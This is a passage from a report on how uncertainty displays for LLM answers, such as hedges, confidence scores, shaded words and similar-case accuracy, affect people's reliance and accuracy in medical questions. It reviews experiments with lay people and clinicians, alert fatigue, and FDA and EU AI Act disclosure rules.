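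## What happens when uncertainty is shown to the reader

An uncertainty display is meant to make a model's doubtful answers look doubtful. In experiments, people respond to these displays, but not always as the designers intended. Some displays have made people agree with the model more often or check fewer sources.

### Formats and levels of detail

Suppose the software has estimated the uncertainty of its answer about the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement. It could present that estimate in at least six ways, shown here with invented examples.

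| Format | What the doctor might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Pulmonary embolism: 72%" | Looks equally exact whether or not anyone has calibrated it |
| Words | "I'm not sure, but this looks like a pulmonary embolism" | Readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase |
| Colour | An amber bar beside the answer | 81% and 99% may get the same colour, while 79% gets another |
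| Highlighted text | "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily", with the dose shaded red | Text without shading may look as if someone has checked it |
| Set of alternatives | "Pulmonary embolism or pneumonia" | Readers may take the first option and ignore the rest |
| Record on similar cases | "Right on 31 of 40 earlier questions about breathlessness after surgery" | Needs marked past cases, and an unusual patient may have no similar ones |

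The designer also has to choose how much text each signal covers. One score can cover the whole answer, or each reasoning step or word can have its own. A single score is quick to read but cannot show that the dose is less certain than the diagnosis. Scores for every word could show this, but they add hundreds of signals to a text that a busy doctor may only skim.

When a designer replaces a single score for the whole answer with shading on individual words, the measure of uncertainty often changes too. Stated confidence and semantic entropy naturally give one score per answer, while token probabilities give one per token.

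### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging phrases on 404 lay people in the US. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and picked the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

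In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was the same in every group.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
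| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The group without AI was the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33.0% of the time.

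The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. So participants became more accurate because they trusted a poor system less, not because the hedges helped them spot its errors. They seem to have become warier of answers without hedges too. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges.

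Random hedging would probably reduce users' accuracy if the AI system were more accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, hedging at random would help on average only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a hospital with a fairly accurate model needs hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers. A model's own hedges may not do this, since they can reflect wording common in its training text.

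Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% compared with 41.3%), while those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system's own limitations (20.7% compared with 7.4%). This roughly matches the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Software that can tell the two apart could use "the record doesn't settle this" for aleatoric uncertainty and "I may not know the current guideline" for epistemic uncertainty, though the experiment didn't test such wording.

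A few participants thought the hedges were meant to protect the company from liability. A doctor who believes this has little reason to check a hedged answer.

### One score, a map of steps or shaded words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared levels of detail in showing uncertainty. Their 192 participants were lay people in the US, nearly all with degrees. They answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which again was right on four and wrong on four. They could click the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

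The four groups saw the same answers but different displays. The first group saw no uncertainty. The second saw a single bar showing the model's stated uncertainty for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others, each with its own stated uncertainty. The fourth saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, and could point at a word to see the exact figure.

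| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

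None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words increased agreement with the AI by about six points, whether it was right or wrong. These effects cancel out when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Step-level scores did not change agreement, but people checked much less. Both the step-level scores and the single score made people slightly less sure of their own answers, and the single score had little other effect.

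The single score's weak effect seems inconsistent with the results for first-person hedges. One possible reason is that a bar is easier to ignore than a hedge at the start of a sentence. Another is that the later participants were already wary. Without an uncertainty display, they agreed with the AI 67% of the time, compared with 81% in the earlier experiment, so agreement had less room to fall. Many said they checked answers because they knew LLMs make mistakes. The two studies used different models and recruited people differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

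### Why more detail can mean less checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the step-level diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant who skipped verification explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information." The diagram set out arguments on both sides and gave each a percentage, as a careful reviewer might. But the same model had written the answer, the arguments and the percentages, so the diagram was not an independent check.

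The scores may still have helped people choose what to check. In the step-level group, participants searched the web on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right. People who saw no uncertainty made no clear distinction between the two. But the step-level group checked less overall, and its answers were no more accurate.

The increase in agreement with shaded words is harder to explain, since one would expect red marks to make readers more doubtful. Perhaps the marks also made the unshaded text look safe, as if it had passed some test. Token probabilities do not justify that assumption, because a model can give an outdated dose a high probability, leaving it unshaded. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

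Checking is also less useful to people who can't judge what they find. One participant reported careful web searches and high confidence but answered only half of the questions correctly, no better than guessing. Doctors would understand the sources better, so a display that prompted them to check might improve their accuracy even though it didn't improve lay people's.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail because the displays also differed in visual design and in the source of their scores. The whole-answer and step-level displays used the model's stated uncertainty, while the word-level display used token probabilities. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to match what current systems would show. Better-calibrated scores might have produced different behaviour.

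### The system's record on similar cases

A display can also show how often the system has been right in the past. A company might advertise that its product is 80% accurate, but this figure is the same for every patient. A hospital could instead report accuracy on past cases that resemble the current one.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in a study of 272 lay people in the US. In a non-medical task, participants saw details such as a person's age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a conventional classifier that was right 80% of the time.

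| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Participants who saw the prediction alone or with the overall accuracy did not do significantly better than those without AI. The groups with case-specific information did significantly better than those without AI, and also beat the 80% they would have scored by copying the AI every time, so they must have rejected some of its errors.

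In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply these results to physicians. They argue that clinical software should report how reliable it has been on similar past cases, and they say this information is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident.

The experiment supports showing case-specific information in general better than it supports showing accuracy on similar people in particular. An ordinary confidence score did at least as well. The group that saw accuracy on similar people scored only two points higher than the group that saw overall accuracy, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 50 people per group. When the AI was wrong but confident, the group that saw accuracy on similar people followed it slightly less often than the group that saw its confidence, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Behzad and colleagues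 chose cases in which confidence and accuracy on similar people were either both above 80% or both below it, so the study couldn't show which to trust when one is high and the other is low.

A record of similar cases still has practical advantages. A doctor can understand "right on 31 of 40 similar questions" without knowing about token probabilities, and the figure comes from marked answers instead of the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But 31 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 88%. Someone also has to decide which questions count as similar. For the woman with the hip replacement, the software could choose questions about breathlessness, surgical patients or anticoagulants, and each group might give a different figure. If it narrows the group to women over 70 with kidney disease after joint surgery, it may find only two or three cases.

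### The harm from a wrong number

The income experiment also tested the effect of misleading numbers. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task. The displayed confidence or accuracy was suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. When the AI was wrong, participants shown either confidence or accuracy followed it less often than those shown only the prediction if the number was low, and more often if it was high.

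Whether such a number helps therefore depends on how many errors come with high confidence. In the experiment, half of the errors did, and showing the number still helped overall. The share can be much higher for LLMs. When researchers removed the correct option from medical exam questions, most of GPT-4o's wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.8. If doctors react as the participants did, showing them GPT-4o's stated confidence would make most of its errors on such questions more persuasive.

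The participants also learned after every decision whether they were right, so they had a chance to discover that the number could mislead. Doctors often get no such feedback, so a hospital should test a score on its own labeled cases before showing it to them. If it cannot, it would be safer to show doctors which test results are missing, or the sources, than an untested percentage.

### What clinicians have been shown

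There is little evidence from clinicians. The experiments on hedging, levels of detail and past accuracy all used lay people, and no study reviewed here randomly assigned doctors to see an LLM's answers with or without an uncertainty score. In the closest experiments, an image classifier advised physicians on dermatology cases, but every suggestion came with a confidence score, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effect of the suggestion.

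In the most relevant result, specialists became better at recognising uncertainty with the help of ConfiDx, the model trained to warn of missing diagnostic evidence. This is encouraging, but it concerns written warnings rather than probabilities.

Interviews suggest that many clinicians would not welcome a percentage. Rahdari and colleagues showed clinicians 14 screen designs for choosing an antibiotic. One participant said of a confidence of 63%, "That doesn't map to any decision I actually make." Another called such figures "fake-precise". Yet one of the most popular designs displayed a large numerical score for each drug, such as 99 for linezolid, beside colour-coded facts about kidney safety and how well the drug reaches the lungs. The clinicians apparently minded numbers less when they ranked the options and pointed to a choice. However, a hurried reader could easily mistake a match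 score of 99 for a 99% chance of being right.

The clinicians also preferred to see all the relevant factors at once and disliked zooming or opening layers. That counts against displays that hide the uncertainty until the reader points at a word. In about 70% of their encounters with a chatbot, they scanned the answer for a drug name, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable. They would often miss a warning in the fourth paragraph, so it needs to be next to the dose or diagnosis it concerns. These findings cover the preferences and behavior of 12 clinicians and don't show which design led to better decisions.

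More detail can also lead physicians to trust wrong advice sooner. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports an experiment that compared local explanations, about the particular case, with global ones, about how the system works in general. When the AI was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians given local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was right. The displays showed explanations rather than uncertainty scores, but an LLM's step-level scores could have a similar effect.

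Doctors may also need help judging what a model can do in general. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had LLMs and physicians analyse nine cases from different specialties, then asked 37 physicians and trainees to score and rank the analyses. Models that did better on medical benchmarks also seemed more capable to these readers, but the gains shrank as benchmark scores rose, so a few extra points made little difference among the top models.

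Case analyses of this kind could help a hospital choose between models or introduce one to its staff, but they do not help a doctor decide whether a particular answer is wrong, and the study did not test whether they do. A good general impression of a model may even make doctors less careful, which is risky because a model that handles most cases well can still invent a dose in another.

Withholding a doubtful answer can still influence a doctor's decision. A doctor who reads "the system has withheld its answer" may conclude that the case is unusual and order more tests, or that the AI found nothing alarming and order fewer. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) points out that researchers often assume a person who sees no prediction will decide exactly as if the AI didn't exist. Estimates of how many errors abstention prevents should therefore account for what doctors do after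 seeing the notice.

Better studies of clinicians are feasible. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, for an experiment on how they weigh AI signals against established tools. A trial of that size could compare how doctors respond to an LLM's answers when they are shown with no uncertainty, with a calibrated score, or with a list of missing findings. It would also need to measure more than whether doctors agree with the LLM. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that judging clinical software by trust and reliance can be misleading. For example, a doctor who rejects a suggested diagnosis but orders a useful scan because of it counts as disagreeing, even though the software helped her patient.

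### Too many warnings

Alert fatigue sets in when clinicians see so many unnecessary warnings that they begin to dismiss them without reading them. An uncertainty display can cause it even if the uncertainty score is good, because most answers are right and the score will mark some of the right ones as doubtful.

GPT-4o's token probabilities on US licensing questions were among the best signals in any of the medical tests. At the best cut-off, they flagged about 28% of answers, including about 87% of the wrong ones, but 66% of the flagged answers were correct.

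As models improve, a larger share of flags are false alarms. Suppose a newer model gets only 30 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the check still catches the same share of errors and flags about 21% of right answers. It would then flag about 200 right answers and at most 30 wrong ones.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 26 |
| Right | 970 | 202 |
| Total | 1,000 | 228 |

Only about one warning in nine would now point to an error. A doctor who checked all 228 warnings would catch 26 mistakes, but she may stop checking after eight false alarms in a row. If she ignored half of the warnings at random, she would catch about 13 mistakes and miss more than half of the total, even though the score looked excellent in testing.

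None of the three experiments with lay participants could measure this fatigue, because each asked for at most 50 decisions, including practice, in a session that typically lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The lower willingness to use a system with first-person hedges is a small hint that hedging can put users off. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. In a hospital, a doctor who feels that way may switch to a chatbot that never hedges.

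Hospitals can reduce the number of warnings by reserving them for claims that could cause serious harm, such as a doubtful anticoagulant dose, and leaving them off minor ones, such as a doubtful suggestion for further reading. Each warning should also help the doctor decide what to do. If it reads "No kidney function result since March", she knows which test to order, but if it reads "confidence: 64%", she has to work out the problem herself. Rahdari and colleagues cite earlier design research arguing that decision support should stay unobtrusive and slow clinicians down only when necessary.

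### What the rules require

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as medical devices. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance interprets binding law but is not itself binding.

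Software has to meet four criteria to avoid being a device. The fourth requires that it let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it needs as input, and how to obtain it
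- a plain-language account of how it works, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation
- patient-specific information and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or unexpected input values

The last item comes closest to uncertainty about an individual case. For the woman with the hip replacement, software could meet it by stating that her record contains no recent kidney test. Under the guidance, the software need not give a probability that its answer is right, and developers may use other approaches if these let the professional review the basis of the recommendation. For an LLM, that basis might include the guideline passages it cites. But when Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, the LLM system that cites dermatology guidelines, physicians usually abandoned a correct answer of their own if they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one.

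The FDA recognises both automation bias and information overload in its guidance, and recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first, with further detail available as needed. It also says that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not explain which decisions count as time-critical.

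Software that fails any of the criteria is generally a device, though the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements in some cases. The guidance does not specify what a device must disclose, so it is not a general disclosure rule for clinical AI.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach and places duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Three articles bear on uncertainty:

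- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that could affect its performance.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.
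- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy figures declared in the instructions.

As adopted, the Act applies these articles to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and to the high-risk uses it lists separately, including emergency patient triage, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Hospitals and developers should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

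Neither the FDA's guidance nor these three articles explicitly require a confidence score for each answer. A developer might use one to help people interpret the output, but could also meet much of the requirement with general instructions and accuracy figures. In the income experiment, information about overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions.

A stricter rule would not necessarily be better. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty until there is more research. If the law required a percentage under every answer, a developer could comply by printing the model's stated confidence of 90% each time, which would give doctors another reason to believe its wrong answers.
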